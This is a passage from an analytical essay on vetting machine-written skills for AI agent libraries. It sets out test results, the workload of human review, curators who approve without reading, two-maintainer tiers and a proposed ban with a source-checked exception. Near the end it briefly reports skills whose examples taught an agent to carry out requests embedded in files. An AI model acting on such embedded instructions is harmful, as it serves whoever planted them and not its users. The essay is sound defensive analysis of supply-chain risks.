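The last test used 18 tasks based on real skills from the library. Each required specific figures from a study, such as a dose or a sample size. The models again solved none without help, but solved 61–78% when the researchers gave them the right skill. These tasks only required looking up an answer in a supplied text, so the results show that the compiled skills contain usable facts, but not that they improve an agent's work in general. The library's own search didn't find the right skill for any task, because it searched only titles.

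None of these tests gave the same agents both human-written and model-written skills based on the same documents. That comparison would isolate the value of human authorship. Kassis and colleagues report no such results for their library either, and they acknowledge they haven't shown that installing it improves scientific work.

These results suggest that a ban would lose little by excluding a model's general advice, but more by excluding facts that an agent learned while working. One example from CNCF is that a particular website builder fails if an author's LinkedIn address isn't a full web address. A model may well not know that, and the next agent would waste time rediscovering it. But the supplier's server is also an unfamiliar detail that worked once, so the lessons most worth keeping are often the ones whose origin most needs checking.

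### Do reviewers read what they approve?

If a library admits machine-written skills after approval, someone has to read them, and there is reason to doubt that this always happens. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) observes that a "curated marketplace" is often just a file of links whose curator looks at names, descriptions and perhaps an introduction, but "never bytes". The post also notes that when users are asked whether they trust a project every time they open one, they click through the dialog. This is commentary by someone who studied these systems, and it includes no count of how often people approve without reading.

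The workload alone makes careful reading unlikely in large libraries. Kassis and colleagues count about 2.96 million tokens in their skills and reference documents, not including scripts. At roughly 0.75 words per token and 240 words per minute, one reading would take over 150 hours:

2,963,180 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 9,260 minutes.

A reviewer would need about 25 hours to read the main instruction files alone. The library has had nearly ten releases a month, although a reviewer would need to reread only what had changed. At five minutes each, SkillCenter's compiled skills would take about 9,500 hours to review, or roughly five years of full-time work. Sha and colleagues call human review effective but unscalable, and these figures support the claim that it is unscalable.

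Superpowers' high rejection rate doesn't measure how many subtle mistakes its maintainers miss. Many of the submissions criticized in the post were duplicates or fixes for problems nobody had, which are easier to catch than a sensible-looking server address.

A second reviewer helps only with mistakes that one of the two could catch. Gitlawb sorts skills into three tiers, and the highest requires approval from two maintainers. A contributor can't claim a higher tier in the skill's own file, because the registry checks a separate list that maintainers control. If each maintainer independently misses 30% of bad lines, 9% will get past both. But if neither has the supplier's page, both will probably miss that the condition about version 3 was lost.

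A library could test how carefully its reviewers read by adding known mistakes to some drafts and counting how many they catch. It would then remove any they missed before release. Some of the mistakes should be conditions missing from otherwise correct advice, since reviewers who catch an obviously dangerous command might still approve a setup skill that omits a condition.

### A ban with an exception

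Most shipped libraries would do better to exclude machine-written instructions by default and admit one only after a named person has compared it with its sources. A complete ban seems too blunt, and ordinary approval seems too weak. The library would publish the reviewer's name, the sources, and any conditions on the advice. For the setup skill, the reviewer would open the supplier's page, find the condition about version 3, and either restore it or reject the line.

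Comparing instructions with their sources takes more work than clicking a button, so a library would have to admit fewer skills or concentrate on the instructions that can do the most damage. Server addresses, install commands, permissions and advice to skip a check should be compared every time. A rule about the tone of replies may need less checking, although Wang and colleagues found one set of skills about replies whose examples taught an agent to carry out requests in files. The comparison wouldn't catch that, so the project would also need to test how agents behave before and after it adds a skill.

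The same comparison should apply to text that a person wrote from an outside page, because a person can lose the condition just as easily. Small projects that can't do these checks would be safer with the full ban, at least for skills that install software or change permissions. They could also delay updates. *Skills registry threat models* reports that managers of ordinary software packages have begun holding back new versions for 24 to 72 hours, but that this isn't yet common for skills. A delay helps only if someone checks the new version during that time and can notice a bad line before it reaches most users.
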